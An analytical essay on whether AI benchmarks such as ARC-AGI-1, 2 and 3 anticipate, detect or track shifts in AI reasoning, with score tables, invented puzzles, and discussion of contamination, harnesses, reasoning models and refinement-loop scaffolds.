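# How benchmarks anticipate and track shifts in AI reasoning

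## What it means for a benchmark to anticipate, detect or track a shift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be science exam questions, bugs to fix in real software, puzzles, or games. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers plot the scores over the years to judge how fast the field is progressing. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of its tasks, so their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Its makers then retire it or issue a new version with changed tasks, scoring, or test conditions.

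François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy and that AI systems of the time mostly failed. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, which released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize claimed that the first two versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents". Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents are systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision.

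If the Foundation is right, benchmarks deserve attention for more than ranking products, because governments and companies could use them to learn what is coming. But predicting a shift is different from tracking it, and a benchmark may do one without the other. It may also detect a breakthrough as it arrives. Telling these apart requires knowing how a score is produced.

### How a benchmark produces a score

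An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. An unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right in colour and position, which ARC Prize calls "pixel-perfect". The score is the share of tasks solved. Other benchmarks are scored differently. For example, ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and a system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

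It matters who has seen a benchmark's tasks. Makers publish some of them as a public set so that researchers can practise. Language models learn from text gathered from the web, so published tasks and their solutions can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. To guard against this, makers withhold a private set. The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy adds a "semi-private" set for testing companies' models over the internet. The companies agree not to retain any of it, but the Foundation concedes that some may leak over time.

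Scores on a benchmark's public and private sets can differ widely. In 2024 ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks when rerun, but only 17% of the semi-private ones. The program was a brute-force search through hand-written operations and had no training data, so contamination can't explain the drop. ARC Prize suggested, among other things, that solvers fitted the public examples too closely and that the public tasks were easier. People who confuse the sets can therefore see a breakthrough where there is none. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes such a case in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. A week after the 2024 competition opened, a post on X announced a score of 51% against a previous best of 34%, but its author had confused the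 public set with the private one.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software and settings with which testers run the benchmark. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. The first let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under the first harness and 99.9% under the second.

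Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts all of this into one line, which in simplified notation reads:

$$S = h_{b,v}(\theta;\ \text{set-up},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}) + \text{error}$$

Here *S* is the score that a model gets on version *v* of benchmark *b* on a given date. θ is the model's underlying ability on that date, which nobody observes directly, and *h* is the way the benchmark turns ability into a score. The set-up is the prompting method or the agent software, the budget is the computation allowed per run, and the judge is whoever or whatever marks the answers. Costa does not estimate the equation, but it is useful because it shows how many things can change a score while θ stays the same. θ may also be narrower than a benchmark's name suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 90%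 on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build a working application.

### One puzzle and three kinds of system

This invented puzzle is an ARC task shrunk to a single row of cells. In the first example, red–blue–blue becomes blue–blue–red. In the second, red–green–blue becomes green–blue–red. The new row to transform is yellow–red–red–blue. The rule is that the first cell moves to the end, so the answer is red–red–blue–yellow. The first example also fits the rule "reverse the row". Only the second example excludes it, because reversing red–green–blue would give blue–green–red.

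A base model is a language model trained to predict text, and it answers without extended reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* applies the label more loosely than some engineers would accept, using it for the single-shot answers of standard models such as GPT-4.5. Reversed sequences are common in text, so a base model might well answer with a reversal, blue–red–red–yellow, which gets two of the four cells right but scores zero.

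A reasoning model might start from the same wrong guess but test it in writing before answering. It might note that reversal fits the first example but fails on the second, then try moving the first cell to the end, which fits both. The extra writing uses test-time compute, which is computation spent while solving a problem rather than during training. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) traces this behaviour from chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, in which the user instructs a model to give intermediate steps, through methods that search and backtrack among lines of thought, to models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded it in training for correct final answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise describes a shift from relying on prompting alone to making deliberate reasoning an aim of training.

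The third system is a base model inside a scaffold, which is software that prompts the model repeatedly, keeps notes, runs tools or checks answers. For the row puzzle, the scaffold has the model write a short program for the rule and runs that program on both examples. The reversal program gets the second example wrong, so the scaffold returns the error to the model and asks for a correction. It submits an answer only when a program reproduces both examples. This cycle of proposing, checking and improving is called a refinement loop. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls it the defining theme of the 2025 competition. Refinement can raise scores considerably. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, GPT-4o alone solved 5%, while a system built by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, solved 43% by having the same model write and refine many programs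 per task.

These categories overlap. According to the Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), chain-of-thought began as an external harness around GPT-3, became an internal one at OpenAI, and was then released as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The paper also notes that a company's model may be using its own tools behind the interface, where testers cannot see them. So when a "model" suddenly scores higher, part of the gain may come from a harness or tool that already existed outside models and is now built in.

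### The three terms and the evidence each one needs

A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do that people would not have expected from the earlier trend, so steady improvement does not count, however fast it is.

To *anticipate* a shift is to predict it. Strictly, only people can do this, and "the benchmark predicted it" is shorthand for someone using the benchmark to make a prediction. The evidence has to be a statement dated before the shift and specific enough to be proved wrong. It should specify which ability is missing, or what kind of method will supply it, and how the scores will then change. A later account of what the benchmark had been showing is much weaker evidence, because by then everyone knows which benchmark to pick.

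A benchmark *detects* a shift if its score changes when the shift happens, in a way that is out of line with its earlier scores and absent from other tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), an essay from a research institute that runs and analyses benchmarks, notes that scores are highly correlated even across nominally different subjects. If a strong new model raises every score at once, any of the tests would have registered the change. A jump on one test alone is more interesting but also more suspect, because a developer who trained on that test would produce the same result. Private tasks and an unchanged harness help to rule this out.

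To *track* a shift is to measure its course afterwards, which requires scores that stay comparable and have room to rise. Ideally the version, harness and budget all stay fixed, but they seldom do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, among the scores Epoch AI collects from outside sources, different models have generally run in different scaffolds even on the same benchmark. When a new version replaces an old one, somebody has to test enough systems on both to establish how the two scales relate; Costa insists that versions be "linked rather than concatenated". The ARC series needs such care because the Foundation gives models the ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tasks with no agent harness, whereas ARC-AGI-3 is interactive and has the two harnesses described above.

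By these definitions, the Foundation's claim looks more modest than its wording. Under the heading "Predictive power", the technical paper calls ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to precisely identify the advent" of fluid reasoning (the ability to handle problems unlike any seen before) in leading AI systems. It describes the main achievement of the first two versions as "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of the new capabilities from late 2024 to late 2025. Identifying an arrival is detection, and quantifying it is tracking. Evidence of prediction has to come from what the makers wrote before late 2024.

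The word "only" is also open to dispute. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, recalls that some mathematics benchmarks saturated when o1 came out, and that scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose sharply around the same time.

On a more charitable reading, a benchmark "predicted" a shift if it detected an earlier change that gave warning of it. Epoch AI's essay suggests that a good suite of tests of AI research ability would be a leading indicator of runaway growth in capabilities. ARC-AGI-1 might have done the same by detecting reasoning in late 2024 and so giving grounds to expect useful coding agents in 2025. That would be useful, but somebody would still have had to draw the inference in time.

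Most benchmark makers aim for less than prediction. The nine questions in the Epoch AI essay include whether AI can do a whole job, how far open models trail closed ones, and whether training in one subject carries over to others. A benchmark can help answer any of these without predicting anything. On the next big moment for AI products, the essay says that "we can't expect to predict exactly" but can guess which abilities would matter, such as fast and reliable use of a computer, and build tests for them. Another of the institute's benchmarks, EBR-bench, has models play a long board game repeatedly to see whether they improve with practice. So far they have shown little or no improvement. The makers of EBR-bench have set it up in advance to detect a specific missing ability, without claiming to know when or how that ability will arrive.

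### Three invented tests

Suppose that every model scores zero on a set of a hundred puzzles for four years, until one company trains a model by a new method and that model solves sixty. If scores on other tests barely change that month, the puzzles have detected a shift. They did not anticipate it, because the earlier scores would have been zero whether the advance was a month or ten years away, and whatever method eventually produced it. The forty unsolved puzzles leave some room to track further progress, but there would be almost none if the new model had solved ninety-eight.

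On a second test, scores climb ten points a year both before and after the new method, so the test does not detect the shift. It may still be a good gauge of general progress, but it is doubtful that it tracks this shift in particular, because the new method may not have improved the ability it measures. Real benchmarks are rarely this clear-cut. GPQA comes fairly close, since it was written before today's reasoning models existed and, on Burnham's account, saturated only two years later. But its scores spiked around o1, so it helped to detect the change as well as to follow it.

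The makers of a third test publish a note with it. They write that models fail because they cannot abandon a first guess, that larger models trained in the old way will keep failing, and that training a model to check its guesses will raise scores above half. If that happens, they anticipated the shift. If a larger model trained in the old way scores above half, they were wrong, even though the score rose. If they had written only that "new ideas" were needed, almost any success would have seemed to confirm the prediction, because whatever worked could have counted as the new idea. The note would be just as good a prediction without the test, but the test provides a way to find out whether they were right.

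### Why failure is not yet a prediction

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* states the Foundation's design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Its designers look for tasks on which current systems do badly. Low scores at launch therefore result from how they chose the tasks, and are little evidence of what will raise scores later.

It is also impossible to tell from a low score alone why a model failed. The model may lack an ability the task requires, but it may also fail because it receives the grid as a long list of numbers, because the record of earlier moves overflows its memory, or because the question is ambiguous. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0.0% on a variant of one game and 0.0% on another when it ran without a harness, a few pages of outside software. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, it scored 97.1% on the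 first and still 0.0% on the second. Someone who saw only the two zeros could not have known which one the harness would raise, or what kind of model would be needed to raise the other.

Hindsight makes it easy to claim that a benchmark anticipated a shift. At any time, AI systems fail many tests, and every large advance lets them pass some of these. Burnham counts three such advances: around GPT-4, with the first reasoning models, and with coding agents. After each one, someone could pick a test that systems had failed until just then and say it anticipated the advance. That claim is justified only if somebody predicted which test systems would start to pass and what kind of advance would let them do so.

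A forecast that existing methods will fail is still useful. According to ARC Prize's history, Chollet hypothesized in 2019 that existing approaches could not easily beat his benchmark. This could have been proved wrong, for instance if language models had passed just by getting larger, but for five years it was not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o. But as the history reports it, the hypothesis did not include a prediction of which method would succeed.

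## ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of reasoning models

ARC-AGI-1 grew out of an argument about what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a program's skill may come from rules its programmers wrote or from an enormous number of practice games. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill in these ways without making it any better at learning something else.

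### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it could not have prepared for. If one leaves out the weights he gives to more and less valuable tasks, his formula amounts to this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

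Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning, and experience is the information about the task that it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from anything the system or its developers had seen. If two systems with the same priors reach the same level at a game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A system that had the solution stored from the start scores close to zero, because the task required almost no generalization. The formula is based on information and leaves out computing power, although Chollet mentions computational efficiency as a possible addition.

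Chollet concedes that nobody can fully measure a system's priors in practice, so he designed the benchmark to limit both priors and experience. It has 1,000 tasks, 200 of which he withheld, with an average of only 3.3 solved examples per task. Every task follows its own rule, so a stored solution to one should not help with the next, and a handful of examples is too few for methods that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together, persist and affect each other on contact, along with small numbers, simple geometry and the idea of acting towards a goal. Chollet says children have all of this by the age of four.

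The share of puzzles solved can stand in for efficiency as long as solvers don't arrive with a great deal of relevant practice.

### A puzzle worked through

In one of the paper's tasks, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a smaller, invented version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1
R . . . B        . . . R B
R . . . B   ->   . . . R B
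. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
. R .        . . .
. . .   ->   . . .
. . .        . R .
. B .        . B .

New grid
. . . . .
B . . R R   ->   ?
. . . . R
```

Example 1 on its own fits several rules. Red might move three cells to the right, or move right until something stops it, or move towards blue. In Example 2 red moves down, and by two cells, which leaves only the rule about blue. In the new grid blue is on the left, so the red shape slides two cells left and stops:

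```
. . . . .
B R R . .
. . R . .
```

Neither example contained a move to the left or an L-shaped object, so copying from the examples fails. The solver has to treat the three red cells as one object and understand what it means for objects to touch. None of this helps much with other tasks in the paper, such as finding the shape that appears most often or extending a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

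### Scores from 2020 to 2025

The scores below come from the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* and three ARC Prize reports: its December 2024 report on o3, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Date | System | Method | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | Brute-force program search | Private | about 20% |
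| 2020 | GPT-3 | Direct answer | Public | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Direct answer | Semi-private | 5% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | Semi-private | 14% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Reasoning | Semi-private | 18% |
| 2024 | Best result of the 2024 competition | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts per task | Reasoning | Semi-private | 75.7% |
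| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per task | Reasoning | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| April 2025 | Released o3, low setting | Reasoning | Semi-private | 41% |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | Reasoning | Semi-private | 53% |

In test-time training, the system makes altered copies of a puzzle's examples and trains briefly on them before answering. The results in the table come from different test conditions as well as different methods. Competition entries ran offline on limited hardware, whereas ARC Prize let public leaderboard entries use the internet and capped only their cost.

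The o3 test had a $10,000 cap, and the run with six attempts per task stayed well within it, at about $26 a task. The run with 1,024 attempts per task cost about $4,560 a task, or $456,000 for a hundred puzzles. It used roughly 172 times as much computation and scored twelve points higher. ARC Prize has since recalculated these cost estimates twice, most recently in December 2025 using the price of a later model, o3-pro. ARC Prize says it could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

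OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had already tested. The released model had less computation available per question, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. At the medium setting, it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. At the high setting, it answered only 37, too few for a score.

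### The argument that ARC-AGI-1 foresaw reasoning models

The case that the Foundation and its founders have made since December 2024 has four premises:

1. ARC-AGI-1 singles out the ability to adapt to new tasks.
2. Base models barely improved on it, although developers made them far larger.
3. Scores jumped when models began to reason at test time.
4. No other benchmark identified the change so precisely.

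Even if all four are true, they amount to detection, since none of them is a dated prediction.

### Do the puzzles measure adaptation?

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview with Chollet and Knoop on 11 June 2024, the day they launched the ARC Prize, Patel asked Chollet whether language models failed because they receive each grid as a string of digits, rather than because they cannot adapt. Chollet replied that a language model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them. So the model can read the grids, but it struggles to find a rule it has not seen before.

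Chollet also had evidence from Jack Cole's solver, which used a small language model and held the record at 35%. Cole used test-time training, which let the model adapt to each puzzle. Chollet said such a solver gets 1% or 2% without it, so the result strongly supports the premise.

But Cole had also trained his model on millions of generated puzzles, the kind of practice that the 2019 design was supposed to make useless. Chollet told Patel that with enough scale "you can always cheat". Brute-force search, which involves no learning, can also solve 50% or more of ARC-AGI tasks, according to ARC Prize's o1 report. Such a search adapts in a sense, because it finds a new program for each puzzle, but few people would call it fluid intelligence.

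Chollet anticipated some of these problems in his 2019 paper, warning that overlap between tasks might allow shortcuts and that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether systems that solve a task have learned its rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks, which is part of the later debate on overfitting.

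The premise is therefore sound for a base model that has not been trained on similar puzzles, but much less secure for a system that has, such as o3-preview.

### How flat were the base models, and how large was the jump?

ARC Prize's o3 report summarized four years of progress as a rise from 0% to 5%, leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ARC Prize had measured at 14% three months earlier. Base models were improving faster than the summary suggests. Still, 14% is a small gain given how much model size and training data had grown since 2020, and it is far below the 43% that Greenblatt's program-writing system achieved with GPT-4o. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did badly in March 2026, so the second premise mostly holds.

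The size of the jump is harder to assess because it depends on the comparison. o1-preview scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, but only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a hundred tasks, that is a difference of about four puzzles, which could easily be chance. o1-preview also took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 for Claude. The ARC scores of September 2024 alone gave little reason to think that something new had arrived.

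The December result was different, but several things had changed at once. OpenAI had a new model, allowed it up to 1,024 attempts per puzzle, and had trained it on ARC tasks. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) gives the number as 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and ARC Prize's first report gives the same proportion, 75%. ARC Prize's April 2025 report gives 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be many more tasks, but this is probably loose wording.

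Mitchell takes it as one of the benchmark's assumptions that a solver should need hardly any training on such puzzles. She thought the winners of the 2024 competition had already violated this assumption with their enlarged training sets. Yet the 2019 paper lets every test-taker use the whole training set, and suggests that developers might use it to familiarize a program with core knowledge, so OpenAI's training was within those rules. The predictive argument depends on how much the training added to the score. ARC Prize disclosed the training, but acknowledged that it had not tested a version without it and so could not tell how much of the performance was due to ARC data.

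There is some indirect evidence. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt says the public test tasks are much harder than the training tasks, and he thinks they also differ somewhat in kind. If the same is true of the semi-private tasks, 300 easier puzzles can hardly have given the model the answers, though they could have taught it what kind of answer to look for. The released o3 provides better evidence. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, though some exposure is likely because many of the tasks are on the web. The model still scored 53%, almost four times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize also notes that typical systems that write a single chain of thought reach a ceiling of about 30%.

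The jump was real but smaller than it looked in December. It is unclear how much of the gap between 75.7% and 53% came from the ARC training, because the two models also differed in other ways, including how much computation they could use.

Scores in the prize competition had been rising since before o1. ARC Prize dates its post about a team called MindsAI breaking "the 40% barrier" to 19 July 2024. MindsAI used test-time training, so a different form of test-time adaptation was already raising scores some two months before anyone outside OpenAI could try a reasoning model. This is evidence in the benchmark's favor, since Chollet had built it to measure adaptation. But those scores would have led people to bet on small models retrained for every puzzle, and the breakthrough that followed came from reasoning models instead.

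### What other benchmarks registered in September 2024

In its o1 report, published on 13 September 2024, ARC Prize asks what could explain the "massive difference" between o1's results on ARC-AGI and on other tests. It names AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI had reported impressive results on both when it announced o1. The same pattern appears, less dramatically, in tests of knowledge. In *Special edition*, a newsletter sent on the day of the release, Thompson (2024) puts o1 at 78.3% on the science questions of GPQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.2%, a lead of 11 points, compared with four on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is rough, because ARC Prize tested o1-preview and Thompson's figures may include results from a stronger version.

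The gains from reasoning models therefore appeared in competition mathematics scores in September, but mostly didn't appear in ARC-AGI-1 scores until December. Mitchell reports that o3 also made enormous progress in December on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that are hard even for mathematicians.

Defenders of the fourth premise can stress the word "precisely". A better score in mathematics might only mean that a model has absorbed more mathematics, while ARC puzzles need so little knowledge that a higher score is better evidence of reasoning. This is a fair point about the design. It could even make o1's low score in September count in the benchmark's favor, if o1 had only learned to repeat familiar kinds of reasoning and o3 was the first model to do more. ARC Prize interpreted o1 this way at the time. It concluded that o1 had learned to "memorize the reasoning" rather than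 the answers, but still worked by fitting a curve to data, as earlier models had.

Three months later, ARC Prize's judgement had changed. Its o3 report says that language models had long lacked the ability to recombine what they know into new programs, and that "the o series of models fixes that". That series includes o1. By 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* was crediting o1 and o3 together with the first demonstration of the new paradigm. If o1 was part of the breakthrough, ARC-AGI-1 barely registered its beginning, while other tests did. If it wasn't, the claim for the benchmark rests on o3-preview, the one model in the series that OpenAI is known to have trained directly on ARC tasks. The word "precisely" is an overstatement in either case, and the Foundation can hardly count o1 as both part of the breakthrough and separate from it.

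### What Chollet and Knoop said before o1

Chollet's 2019 paper contains the earliest statement that might count as anticipation. It sketches a solver that uses program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples. Developers would first create a small programming language that expresses core knowledge. For each puzzle, the solver would generate programs in this language that turn the example inputs into the outputs, then run the three most likely programs on the new grid.

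The interview with Patel is more useful, because by then language models were the main contender and Patel kept asking what would happen next. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and that if one did, he would want to know whether it had trained on millions of similar puzzles. Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve. Six months later, o3-preview passed 80%, though only at its more expensive setting. In Knoop's defense, nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, which required 85% from a program that ran within the competition's limits, and the 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2. But both men plainly expected a longer wait.

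Chollet correctly identified what was missing. He said that a language model in ordinary use is frozen, meaning that it answers a prompt without learning anything on the fly, and that it needs a way to adapt to the task in front of it. He praised Cole's test-time training for providing one. He expected the system that eventually succeeded to be mostly a program search. The outer search would try combinations of logical operations, guided by deep learning, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick which moves to calculate.

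Patel presented Chollet with a different forecast from friends who were optimistic about language models. They too thought that size alone was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, so that a model would favour lines of reasoning that turn out to be correct. They thought this was relatively straightforward and expected it within a couple of years. Chollet answered that it was an empirical question, and that he considered reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part".

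Three months later OpenAI released o1 and said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The friends had come much closer than Chollet to predicting the method, and if anything they were too cautious about the timing. Nothing in the interview suggests that they got the idea from ARC, which several of them had not heard of.

The interview also bears on the Foundation's claim to have predicted coding agents. Chollet described programmers as using language models to replace Stack Overflow, a website where they find code to copy. He expected a system that solved ARC to change programming by letting people show a computer a few examples of the output they want, as his 2019 paper had also proposed. Coding agents instead mostly take instructions in ordinary language, then write and test the code themselves.

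ARC Prize published *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* on 28 October 2024, more than six weeks after o1-preview. In December, it cited o1 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, as working examples of AI that had moved beyond pure deep learning towards program search. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they were easier to fit to the facts after o1-preview's release, and neither is a forecast of o1. The only forecast from this period concerned o1's successors and did badly. The September report predicted that systems like o1 would keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning on the fly, but before the year ended, by ARC Prize's own account, o3-preview was adapting to tasks it had never encountered.

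### Did o3 confirm Chollet's view of language models?

Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from the same result. In the o3 report, he argues that the model showed how little could be gained by scaling up the earlier approach, and that it worked by a form of the guided program search he had recommended. In his account, o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program in ordinary language that the model writes and then carries out.

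He admits two major differences from what he had meant by program search. First, a chain of thought is not code, so the system cannot test it by running it on the examples, which is how the 2019 solver separated good candidate programs from bad ones. Another model has to judge it instead. Second, the system depends on reasoning that human experts have written out and labelled.

It is unclear whether o3 searches. OpenAI has not explained how it works, and Chollet presented his account as speculation. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who called the comparison with tree search "misguided" and thought that o1 and o3 might just be one language model generating text. If Lambert is right, the outer structure that Chollet expected to be a program search is a language model.

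Chollet and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as" a program in natural language. This avoids the dispute because it holds whether or not the model searches, but it also makes the theory very hard to refute. Any model that writes out its steps before answering now counts as synthesizing a program. Chollet was already using "program synthesis" broadly before o1 came out, when he told Patel that test-time training was effectively a form of it. But using the term so broadly made it less useful for predicting which methods would succeed.

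In 2024, Chollet argued that a model which only retrieves and blends stored patterns will fail on new puzzles however large it gets. Base models' results on ARC-AGI-1 have borne this out, and the optimists Patel quoted did not really dispute it. Chollet also recommended looking beyond language models. He called them an "off-ramp" on the path to general intelligence and said they had drawn resources away from better ideas. The evidence is against him on this second point, because the advance he later called a genuine breakthrough came from a company that had kept working on language models and trained one to reason.

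Chollet had also told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of one adapting on the fly to something truly new to it. By December he accepted that o3 did this, but he classed it as a departure from the language-model paradigm, so he could change his mind about o3 without changing it about language models. In a more limited version of his old criticism, he and his colleagues still argue that reasoning models are tied to what they know, and that they reason reliably only in fields that their training data covers well and where their answers can be checked.

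## ARC-AGI-2: whether gains from scaffolding foretell gains in models

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview's breakthrough on the first version. Over the following year, programmers outside the big AI companies set several records on it by building scaffolds around models they had not trained. Each time, a model from one of those companies soon reached a similar score without the scaffold. If that pattern is dependable, scaffold scores can help people anticipate gains in models, which is more useful than detecting them afterwards.

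### Harder puzzles in the same format

Like ARC-AGI-1 tasks, ARC-AGI-2 tasks consist of coloured grids with a few solved examples, and the test-taker gets two attempts, but the newer tasks require combining more ideas. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods tried on the series, reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps. To guard against brute-force search, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every evaluation task that a contestant had solved in the 2020 competition and wrote new tasks in which rules interact.

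*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tasks. In one, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outline. In another, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In a third, the solver places objects one after another, and each position depends on the one before, so the solver must place the first four to work out where the fifth goes.

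The designers tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who worked alone at computers and earned a fee plus $5 for each task they solved. The designers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it. They also divided the tasks among the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that people found the three sets about equally hard, which had not been true of ARC-AGI-1.

The Foundation has since described ARC-AGI-2 tasks as taking people ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the times at about 300 seconds and 30 seconds. But the 2025 study found an average of 2.7 minutes, or roughly 160 seconds, for ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If the 30-second figure is right, the increase is closer to fivefold.

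### The designers' forecast

In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that early data suggested o3 might score "under 30% even at high compute" on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that the released o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting. They treat any score below 5% as noise.

The forecast was about o3-preview, which OpenAI never released. Using puzzles carried over from the first version, ARC Prize (2025) estimated in its launch post that o3-preview would score about 4% at its low setting and perhaps 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computation per task. The forecast was therefore probably right, but it was also loose, since scores of 3% and 29% would both have satisfied it.

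The half of the claim about people is harder to check. The average tester scored 60%, but that does not refute the claim, which is about smart people. ARC Prize also reports 100% for a "human panel", but only because each task had to be solved by at least two people to be included. A headline that puts people at 100% and o3 at 3% therefore compares one model with the best two of up to ten people on each task.

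When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it argued that AI "still needs new ideas", and *ARC-AGI-2*, its web page for the benchmark, states that new algorithms or novel systems would be needed to match human efficiency. In its review of the 2025 competition, published on 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) separated accuracy from efficiency. It judged that closing the remaining gap to the grand prize's 85% was mainly a matter of engineering, and that only efficiency still required new science. Within ten weeks Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that reasons at greater length, scored 84.6%. The forecast about accuracy looks good, although Google has not explained everything it changed, so nobody outside the company can be sure that engineering was enough.

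The efficiency half has been tested less. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announces that 2026 is the benchmark's last year in the contest and the top entry will win the grand prize.

### Inside a refinement loop

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, held the record on ARC-AGI-1 in early December 2024. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives his score as 53.6%. That system wrote Python programs and improved them over several generations. In September 2025 he set a record of 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, against a previous best of 25%, with a similar system that wrote its rules in English. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains how it handles a puzzle:

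1. Grok 4, a reasoning model from the company xAI, writes 30 candidate rules.
2. Other copies of Grok 4 apply each rule to the solved examples as if they did not know the answers. The program scores the rule by how many examples come out right, with partial credit for correct cells.
3. If no rule is perfect, the program sends the best five back to the model one at a time. With each it includes the grids that the rule produced, the correct grids, and a comparison that marks the differences. The model revises the rule.
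4. If there is still no perfect rule, the program puts the five best into a single prompt and asks for five new ones that combine their strengths.

Suppose that in a simplified stacking puzzle, shapes with a red outline go left and shapes with a blue outline go right. The candidate rule "stack the shapes on the left" gets the red example right and the blue one wrong. Comparing the rule's output for the blue example with the correct answer shows a correct stack on the wrong side. This strongly suggests that the stacking is right and the side depends on something else, so the model can look for what differs between the two examples. Without the comparison, the model would have no information except that the rule had failed.

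Berman switched to English because many ARC-AGI-2 rules became long and brittle when written as code. But rules written in English are harder to check reliably. Python does exactly what the program specifies, whereas a model following English instructions may make a mistake and give a good rule a bad score. His choice may have had more to do with the models available at the time than with the puzzles. Five months later, the AI company Imbue (2026) described its own loop, which went back to Python but asked the model to explain the rule in words before coding it.

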